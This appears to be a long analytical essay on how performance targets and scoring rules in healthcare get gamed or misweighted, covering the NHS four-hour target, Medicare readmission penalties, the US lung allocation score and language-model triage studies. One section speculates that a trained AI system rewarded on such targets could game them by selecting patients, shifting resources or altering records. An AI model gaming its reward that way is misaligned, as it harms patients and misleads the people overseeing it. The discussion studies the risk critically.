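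Chance is another reason for surgeons to avoid very sick patients. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that when only about 2% of patients die, one extra death greatly changes a surgeon's result for the year. An average surgeon who does 100 operations with a 2% risk of death has about a one in seven chance of four or more deaths, at least double the average rate. A surgeon who fears public disgrace might turn away a very sick patient even if the risk adjustment is right on average.

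### England's four-hour target

The English target for emergency departments is the best evidence that a measure can save lives even when people game it. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this threshold to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in any week also paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, while it received an average of $140 for treating a patient.

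Bevan and Hood cite official figures in which the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But in 2004/05, when hospitals reported that 96% of patients met the four-hour target, only 77% of patients in a national survey reported stays within that limit.

Some of the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe involved altering records or definitions. To meet a separate target for finding patients a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In a third of ambulance trusts, investigators found that someone had "corrected" response times to come in under the eight-minute limit. Hospitals also shifted effort, cancelling operations and bringing in extra staff while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four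 hours.

The worst documented harm came from a different target, a limit on waiting times for new eye patients. A large hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and this caused at least 25 patients to lose their sight over two years. On the four-value ward, a system rewarded only for recovery does the same thing when it takes resources away from protecting patients' dignity.

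Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, later estimated how the four-hour target affected patients. The target applied to every hospital in England, so they had no untreated group for comparison and instead used the spike in departures just before four hours. More than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the limit, and the researchers estimated the smooth pattern of departures that would have occurred without the target.

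The four-hour target shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths by 14% within 30 days and 3% within a year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) puts the reduction at about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. The target also raised admissions by about 12%. Many of these additional patients received little treatment, and hospitals plausibly admitted them just to meet the target.

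Those extra admissions could have explained the fall in deaths, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and the effect didn't vary with how easily a hospital could admit people. The largest reductions were in conditions that need fast treatment, such as sepsis and stroke, and there were none in several cancers. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a separate study of more than five million patients, which linked admission delays of six to eight hours to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed.

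The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that hospitals didn't choose which patients to hurry according to their chance of survival. Patients on either side of the limit looked similar in the available data, but doctors know things that aren't in the data. The study also counts only emergency patients, so it can't include anyone harmed by a cancelled operation. The target's effect on the health service as a whole is therefore still unknown.

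The benefit probably depended on how demanding the target was. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 250 of them need a bed. If the hospital sends the other 750 home within four hours, a 95% target requires it to find beds in time for 200 of the 250. The government's interim target of 78%, which replaced the 95% target, requires it to do so for only 30. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM, 2025) objected that a threshold this low draws staff towards patients they can treat and discharge quickly. According to Patient Safety Learning, NHS England's plans in early 2026 for reaching 78% singled out children, patients who didn't need admission and "near miss" breaches.

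### Adding a second waiting time

Officials have since tried to protect the sickest patients by adding a measure of 12-hour waits. In 2024/25 NHS England offered £150 million to hospital trusts with the best or most improved results, with separate awards for four-hour and 12-hour performance. *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025) reports that one trust raised its four-hour figure from 67.1% in February 2025 to 88.4% in March, the month that decided some of the awards. Three trusts that had surged into the top ten dropped out in April, and the one with the largest gain had the steepest decline over the following months.

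This looks like gaming, but the national figures don't show that the money had much effect. Four-hour performance rose by 1.6 points between February and March, when winter pressure usually eases, compared with 3.3 points the year before. Boothman and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough basis for crediting the incentives. They also found that a reporting rule let some trusts add minor-injury patients to the figures for their main department, which made it look better without any change in the department itself.

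Separate awards let a trust pursue the four-hour measure and ignore 12-hour waits. Boothman and colleagues recommend making four-hour awards conditional on a minimum standard for 12-hour waits. The main award in the 2026 scheme did this by requiring trusts to see 90% of patients within four hours and keep 12-hour waits below 5%. RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that 77.1% of patients met the four-hour limit in March 2026, the best result since 2021, but almost one in ten still waited 12 hours or more. Every trust was eligible, so nobody can say how much of the small improvement came from the new condition.

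Long waits also have causes that a target alone cannot remove. RCEM blames a shortage of free beds, and Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* found that the board of one London hospital attributed its longest waits mainly to delayed discharges and rising demand. In *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending, suggested in September 2026 that bed occupancy may be limiting progress. It also reported that the share of people waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. NAO's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* puts four-hour performance at 74.9% for 2025–26.

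### Readmission penalties in the United States

Since October 2012 Medicare has cut payments to American hospitals by up to 3% if too many of their patients are readmitted within 30 days. The first conditions it covered were heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission is often a sign of poor care, but it can also keep a patient alive, and a patient who dies at home is not counted as a readmission.

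Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied about 115,000 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After the programme began, risk-adjusted readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) used a much larger set of Medicare records and found that deaths after discharge rose faster among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after the government announced the programme, but not among heart attack patients.

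Khera and colleagues (2018) analysed similar records and disagreed. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the announcement, and Khera and colleagues found no change in the trend that coincided with the programme. Hospitals had also begun to treat more milder cases without admission, so admitted patients may have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed. The penalties applied nationally, as the four-hour target did, so researchers are left to argue about how the earlier trend would have continued without them. The harm is plausible, but these studies don't establish it.

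The success of the penalties is also uncertain. Ody and colleagues (2019) found that roughly half of the apparent fall in readmissions came from a change in billing standards that let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. The extra diagnoses made patients look sicker, so the adjusted rate fell without any change in how many were readmitted.

### Algorithms that predict the wrong thing

An algorithm can cause similar harm when nobody is trying to improve a score. Many American health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. Cost data are easy to get from insurance claims. But less money was spent on Black patients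 than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the program gave them lower scores.

At the score that automatically qualified patients for the scheme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem, which was that the designers had used cost as a measure of illness.

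The researchers then changed what the algorithm predicted. In their own tests, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer, using data on 3.7 million patients, and found that an index combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

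Adding a value produced this large correction because the new term contained the information that cost lacked. The gain per bed likewise added missing information to the triage reward. However, the 84% measures how the scores changed, not whether anyone became healthier. Recorded conditions are also a proxy. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses are never recorded, and the new index would miss those too.

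A model that predicts outcomes accurately can still do harm, as van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) show in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (*Patterns*). If doctors give less care to patients who are predicted to do poorly, those patients do worse, and the model appears accurate.

Suppose a ward has beds for twenty serious and twenty critical patients, and a model correctly predicts that 80% of the serious and 40% of the critical will recover. The hospital decides that 40% is too low and stops giving beds to the critical patients. Their recovery rate falls to 5%, so 1 of the twenty recovers instead of 8. This makes the model look better on a standard test, which measures how often it gives a patient who recovered a better prediction than one who didn't, with ties counting as half. Its score rises from 71% to 88%, because nearly all the critical patients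 now fail to recover.

A different check, comparing predictions with results, would expose the problem in this example, because the model predicted that 40% of the critical patients would recover and only 5% did. But the hospital might retrain the model on the new records. It would then predict 5%, which is accurate for as long as these patients go without beds, and the records would no longer contain evidence that a bed helps them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions match the results both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding treatment, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome. Hospitals therefore need to test what happens to patients when doctors use a model, which they can't learn from its accuracy.

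### How far the evidence applies to trained systems

Selection is the mechanism most likely to carry over to trained systems. It requires only that a system can influence who gets treatment and that some patients have better prospects than the score allows for. A surgeon trying to beat risk adjustment has only a few impressions of each patient to go on, while a trained system could use any pattern in thousands of records. In the frail and robust example, a system trained on adjusted scores would learn to favour robust patients if it could identify them from anything in its data, such as a note about how they walked into the room.

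An AI system can move effort as hospitals do only to the extent that it controls resources. For example, a system that chooses drug doses could cancel eye appointments only if it also scheduled clinics. The risk of an AI system altering records is harder to judge, because hospital staff fill in the forms used to judge them, while many medical AI systems can't edit such records. The risk would become real if the same system, or one trained on the same reward, drafted notes or assigned diagnosis codes.

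People also have reasons not to game a target, which a system lacks unless its designers supply them. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures, so most apparently did not. But if a single trained system were installed in every hospital and learned to raise its reward by gaming, it would do so in all of them.

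The good results of the four-hour target may not carry over to machines. Doctors working under it still wanted their patients to live and were accountable for what happened to them, so they met the limit largely by treating people faster. The target itself did not require treatment. A hospital could meet it perfectly by sending every patient home on arrival, and a system rewarded only for meeting the target would get no more reward for treating them.

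## Allocation rules that already weigh several values

Since March 2023, a computer in the United States has ranked people waiting for a donor lung by adding up points for eight attributes, including how soon they are likely to die and how far away the donor is. This lung composite allocation score is in effect a multi-value reward with linear weighting, and official reports show what has happened to patients under it. Those results are better evidence about the choice of values and weights than about optimisation, because nobody has trained a system to maximise the score. The only optimisation pressure comes from hospitals trying to get organs for their own patients.

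### How the lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Before 2023, the OPTN sorted candidates into groups, such as those who shared the donor's blood type and were within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, and used a medical score only to rank people within each group. This was a form of strict priority, so a dying patient 251 nautical miles away could come after a much healthier one 249 nautical miles away.

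The composite score has no groups. Each attribute has a weight, which is the most points a candidate can get for it, and a rating scale converts the candidate's details into a percentage of those points (HRSA, *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*). The table compares the current weights with the original ones, which come from Swanner (2023), *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*.

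| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant (less is better) | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Past donation of an organ | 5 | 4.7222 |

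One of HRSA's worked examples is a 69-year-old with restrictive lung disease.

| Attribute | Candidate's details | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 200 of the next 365 days | 13.69% | 3.2324 |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,270 of the first 1,826 days | 69.55% | 16.4215 |
| Distance | 260 nautical miles | 85.93% | 12.8895 |
| Past donation | Yes | 100% | 4.7222 |
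| Blood type | B | 44.76% | 2.1138 |
| Height | 195 cm | 18.23% | 0.8609 |
| Antibodies | Rule out 51% of donors | 9.51% | 0.4491 |
| Under 18 when listed | No | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | 40.6894 |

The rating for survival without a transplant is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24, where d is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the next year. The rating rises fastest for the sickest people. A candidate whose expected survival drops from 365 days to 200 gains 3.2 points, and a further drop to almost none adds another 20.

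The two survival terms have equal weights but different effects. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report that about half of the candidates on the list at the end of 2024 could expect to live between 1,360 and 1,485 days after a transplant. The difference between the ends of that range is worth only 1.6 points, so survival after surgery rarely separates typical candidates, while urgency can raise a dying patient's score far above the rest. Valapour and colleagues found no clear tendency for lungs to go to people with better long-term prospects.

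The weights also determine some difficult trade-offs. Other things being equal, a candidate with 70 expected days who is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor ties with one with 200 expected days who is 400 nautical miles away.

The score estimates what will happen to each patient with and without a transplant, information that the recovery rate in the triage example lacked. A patient who would do nearly as well without new lungs gets almost no points for urgency.

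### Deaths and transplants after the change

*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compares the year before the change with the year after. The combined rate of deaths on the waiting list and removals of people who had become too sick for surgery fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person waiting for one year). Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, a rate that can exceed 100 because most candidates wait much less than a year. OPTN (2023) counted 82 deaths and removals in the first six months after the change, down from 111 in the six months before. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* reports that survival six months after surgery stayed the same, so transplanting sicker people does not seem to have caused more early deaths.

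The new ranking probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement. A ranking can't increase the supply of lungs, and hospitals still transplanted about 17% of the lungs that donors could have provided, so the extra transplants came mainly from extra donors. The change also took effect nationwide at once, leaving no comparison group.

Later figures are less encouraging. Valapour and colleagues report that adult deaths before transplant fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024, even though the transplant rate reached a record 351.7. They suggest that the death rate may fluctuate for a while because the new system quickly removes the sickest people from the list. This is plausible, but checking it will take more years of data.

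The effects on access are mixed. Lungs now travel 500 miles or more in over half of transplants, up from fewer than 15% before the change. People shorter than 150 cm, who have trouble finding lungs that fit, now get transplants at a higher rate than people between 150 and 160 cm. The 150 to 160 cm group had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024, and Valapour and colleagues think the score may underestimate its disadvantage because the steep curve reserves most of the height points for the very shortest. Black candidates still have the lowest transplant rate, 249.6 per 100 patient-years compared with 365.8 for white candidates. That gap is older than the score, and none of the eight attributes addresses it directly.

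### The mistake over blood type O

Patients with type O blood can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every blood type. The old rules protected type O candidates by usually offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced this protection with points for blood type, which had a weight of 5. But the rating scale was so steep that type O candidates received only 0.455 points, about 0.41 more than type A candidates.

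Swanner reports that in the first three months, transplants for type O candidates fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. These patients also waited longer, and they were sicker than other recipients when they got their transplants.

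The committee that designed the score had considered giving type O candidates more points. It decided against this because simulations predicted that type O candidates would get more transplants under every option, so extra points might be unfair to everyone else. But the simulations had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, including lungs their bodies would reject.

The board approved a correction in September 2023. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5, for type B from 0.2439 to 2.2382 and for type A from 0.0455 to 0.3032. Type O transplants rose by 11.6% over the next three months, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type*. Weiss and Hawkins found that the type O transplant rate returned to about its level before the new score. The rate was still the lowest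 of any blood type in 2024. However, death rates were similar for most blood types, so the remaining gap may be less harmful than it appears.

This was misweighting, but the official weight for blood type was 5 both before and after the correction, so anyone who checked only the list of weights would have missed it. A debate about values would not have revealed it either, because the committee already agreed that type O patients deserved equal access, and the error came from a faulty simulation it had relied on.

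The mistake was discovered quickly because the OPTN had planned to count transplants separately for each blood type. It would not have shown in the overall figures, where transplants rose and deaths fell. Doctors' requests for exceptions to the score may have been another warning. In the first year, the number of registrations with at least one request rose from 169 to 307. Monthly requests fell after the correction, then levelled off.

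### A second change to the weights

In October 2025, HRSA reported that the organisations that place organs had been skipping people on the lists more often since the new score began. One likely reason is that the top of a list can now include hospitals all over the country, which makes it slower to place lungs that won't last long. The board responded by voting 30–2 to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by one-eighteenth.

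The board's minutes, OPTN (2025), show that the lung committee had doubts. Its modelling linked distance weights above 15 to more deaths on the waiting list, and skipping had already fallen almost to its earlier level. The committee voted 9–0, with three abstentions, that a weight of 15 and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board had to act immediately. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, describes the committee as unanimously opposed, a stronger claim than the minutes support. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after a year unless the board adopts them permanently.

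Public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* show how hard it is to change one weight without affecting other values. Two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida objected that older people with scarred lungs already lose points for expected survival and may need lungs from distant donors. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, pointed out that the board had cut the type O points it raised only two years earlier, and that nobody had modelled the combined effect of all the changes to blood type points. Sinha would rather take all five points from children's priority.

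### Heart allocation and temporary devices

Hospitals can change a candidate's treatment, though not their height or blood type. Score designers have tried to limit such influence on scores. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* notes that the earlier lung score, introduced in 2005, left out time on the waiting list, which patients or doctors could easily affect. The current score still reflects some treatments, since a candidate's need for a ventilator affects their estimated survival.

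Heart allocation depends more directly on the treatment a patient receives. In October 2018, the OPTN replaced its three priority levels for adults with six. A patient with a temporary device, such as a balloon pump placed in the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for the second-highest level. A stable patient with a permanently implanted pump usually waits in the fourth. After the change, doctors used temporary devices much more often before transplants and implanted fewer permanent pumps.

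Some of the rise in use may be gaming, if doctors chose a device because it moved the patient up the list. But the new rules also shortened waits for the sickest patients, and a temporary device makes more medical sense for a two-week wait than for a six-month one. The rise is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be whether patients' blood pressure and blood flow before they got the device showed that they needed it.

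Even if every doctor acts in good faith, patients can end up worse off. Suppose twenty equally ill patients are waiting for ten hearts, and a device puts a patient at the front of the queue but causes a serious complication in 5% of cases. If only one patient gets the device, that patient is almost certain to get a heart. If all twenty get it, each is back to a 50% chance, and on average one of them has a serious complication. The devices would have to keep enough patients alive during the wait to outweigh that harm.

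In September 2023, the board took up tighter requirements for these devices (OPTN, 2023). Hospitals would generally have to show that drugs had failed before a device could raise a patient's priority. This makes gaming harder, but a patient's priority still depends partly on what the doctor chooses to do.

### Pandemic rules for ventilators

When US hospitals feared in 2020 that they would run out of ventilators, many adopted point systems based on earlier work by ethicists. White and colleagues proposed in 2009 that each patient should get 1 to 4 points for each of short-term prognosis, long-term prognosis and age, and that ventilators should go to the patients with the lowest totals. A 30-year-old with serious organ failure and no other illness might get 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points. A 65-year-old with mild organ failure and no other illness might get 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 points, so the rule would treat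 their claims as equal.

In the same year, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel proposed a "complete lives" system. It combines priority for younger people, prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in emergencies, a person's usefulness in saving others, without assigning them numerical weights. It favours adolescents and young adults over infants. They rejected treating the sickest first, which the lung score partly does, because that approach ignores how well patients will do afterwards.

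Both proposals reward a good prognosis, which caused the failure on the triage ward. The problem is much smaller for ventilators if every patient in the queue would die without one, because the chance of surviving with a ventilator then equals the gain from having it. The problem would return if hospitals also ranked patients who could manage on an oxygen mask, since those patients would often have the best prognosis and the least to gain.

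Disability advocates objected that points for long-term prognosis count people's existing conditions against them. Those points also overlap with the points for age, so an older patient can lose out twice for the same reason. Another objection is that the usual measure of short-term prognosis can overstate Black patients' risk of dying, because it includes creatinine, a blood test of kidney function that tends to give higher readings in Black patients. White later proposed a correction that gives extra priority to people from deprived areas. Few hospitals formally used these rules to refuse anyone a ventilator, so there are no results to compare with those of the lung score.

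### Where the weights come from

The OPTN used several methods to choose weights for the lung score. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a statistical model to the old system's ranked lists to see whether a points system could approximate them. An article by Valapour reports that several rounds of this kind of analysis led to weights of 15% for patients' biology and 20% for the groups the policy set out to help, though the final policy gave those groups 25%. Weights that come from past rankings carry over past priorities, so if the old system gave short people too little priority, a model fitted to its lists will too.

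OPTN (2020) also asked the transplant community to compare goals two at a time, such as medical urgency and access for patients under 18. A standard method then turns the answers into weights. If people think urgency matters as much as survival after surgery and three times as much as biology, urgency and survival each get 43% of the weight and biology gets 14%. The OPTN broke the answers down by demographic group, which could show whether one group's priorities dominated the average.

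The OPTN used simulations to narrow the remaining choices, the same ones that had the blood type error. They tested weights of 10, 15 and 20 for distance, and gave urgency either the same weight as survival after surgery or twice as much. The OPTN chose a weight of 10 for distance and equal weights for urgency and survival.

Asking how important a factor is in general leaves out its rating scale, where the blood type mistake was. Under the original score, a type O candidate with 200 expected days tied with an otherwise identical type A candidate with 190. Under the current score, the same type O candidate ties with a type A candidate who has 118. People can judge pairs of patients like these more easily than percentages, and a few such pairs might have revealed the mistake before any patient lost a transplant.

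### Values in language models' triage decisions

Several researchers have tested whether language models can make such judgements or follow those that people give them. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used 62 written triage scenarios, which cover six attributes:

- fairness
- utilitarianism
- risk aversion
- following protocol
- continuing to treat current patients
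- moral desert, or favouring people who have behaved well

Each scenario has options that show a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers tested small open models, first with no instructions about values and then with a description of the attribute and the level they wanted.

Without instructions, the largest model, Llama 2 13B, chose the high option 49% of the time. In the most effective version, the researchers sampled five answers to a prompt asking for the high level and five to a prompt asking for the low level, and counted each answer to the prompt for the unwanted level against the option it picked. The model then chose correctly 83% of the time when they wanted the high level and 86% when they wanted the low one. The researchers could therefore steer it away from values such as fairness about as easily as towards them, so whoever writes the instructions still chooses the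 values. Another model, Falcon 7B, barely improved.

These models are old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more reliably. A bigger limitation is that most scenarios test one attribute at a time and have labels meant to be obvious, so they don't show how a model would weigh fairness against saving more lives.

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined less obvious choices. For each of 200 pairs of invented patients, three chatbots and Kohane, a doctor, separately chose which patient a doctor should see first. The chatbots' agreement with Kohane was between 0.17 and 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On pairs marked as hard, it was between 0.01 and 0.11. Because the study compared the chatbots with only one doctor, it can't show whether a second doctor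 would have agreed with Kohane more often.

Kohane then gave the chatbots 100 of the doctor's decisions as examples and measured the effect with the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = change in agreement with the doctor + λ × change in agreement between the model's own repeated runs.

Some chatbots that had done well got worse after seeing examples. Small changes in the preferences they had to match, such as giving priority to everyone with eye pain, greatly changed which chatbot did best.

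The index is a weighted sum of two values, and it can mislead in the same way as the other sums. Kohane set λ to 1, so a model whose agreement with the doctor falls by 0.1 while its consistency rises by 0.5 scores 0.4, the same as a model whose agreement rises by 0.4 with no change in consistency. Training a model to raise this index could therefore produce one that reliably makes decisions the doctor rejects.

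Another approach is to have models with different values debate. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two models debate for three rounds about how to divide a hospital's resources among eight invented patients, with only three intensive-care beds and two ventilators. One model receives documents about an ethical theory. The other receives no ethical guidance, or is told to prioritise certain groups, based on characteristics such as race, age or wealth, above clinical need.

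The debates sometimes ended in an allocation that met fairness criteria neither model would have met alone. The model with the ethical theory reduced its opponent's bias but didn't eliminate it. Even models given a theory did not consistently do best by that theory's measure. Debate could therefore be a useful safeguard when a biased system is already taking part, though a hospital that knew about the bias would do better to remove it.

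Chaki and colleagues relate these limits to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies to rankings that show only the order of the options, so it does not apply to the lung score, which uses amounts. Using amounts, however, requires someone to decide how much of one value is worth a given amount of another.

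### Whether the values share a common scale

Some philosophers argue that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. The lung score gives a past organ donor 4.7222 points, the same number it gives for one extra year of expected survival after a transplant. It is hard to say what would make that number right, because a past donor's claim rests on gratitude for something already done, while an extra year of life is a future benefit.

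The usual reply is that allocation forces a choice anyway. When a lung becomes available, somebody has to receive it within hours, and a committee that refuses to compare gratitude with survival still has to rank someone first. That ranking implies weights even if nobody writes them down. Stewart and colleagues, for example, could look for implicit weights in the old system even though it used groups. Written weights are at least easier to criticise and correct, as the type O case showed.

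The reply gives a convincing reason to have a rule, but it doesn't show that the values share a scale. Suppose a committee can't decide between a past donor and another patient who can expect to live a year longer after the transplant. If their claims were equal, adding one day to the other patient's expected survival should decide the case for that patient. Most people would probably still be undecided, which suggests that the two claims are hard to compare rather than equal.

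The lung score does not account for this kind of doubt. A candidate with 40.6894 points ranks above one with 40.6893, a difference equivalent to about 11 minutes of expected survival over five years, even though no medical prediction is that precise.

One alternative is to draw lots between candidates whose scores are within a point of each other, but this leads to inconsistencies. If three candidates have 40, 40.8 and 41.6 points, the middle one ties with both others, but the highest beats the lowest. Fixed bands, such as 40 to 41 and 41 to 42, would prevent this but would bring back sharp boundaries like the old 250-mile circle.

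A more promising approach ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher under every set of weights that people consider reasonable, and leaves the remaining choices to a lottery or a committee. An automated triage system could do this by discarding the allocations that lose under all of those weights and showing doctors the rest. With poor measures, it could still discard the best allocation before the doctors saw it.
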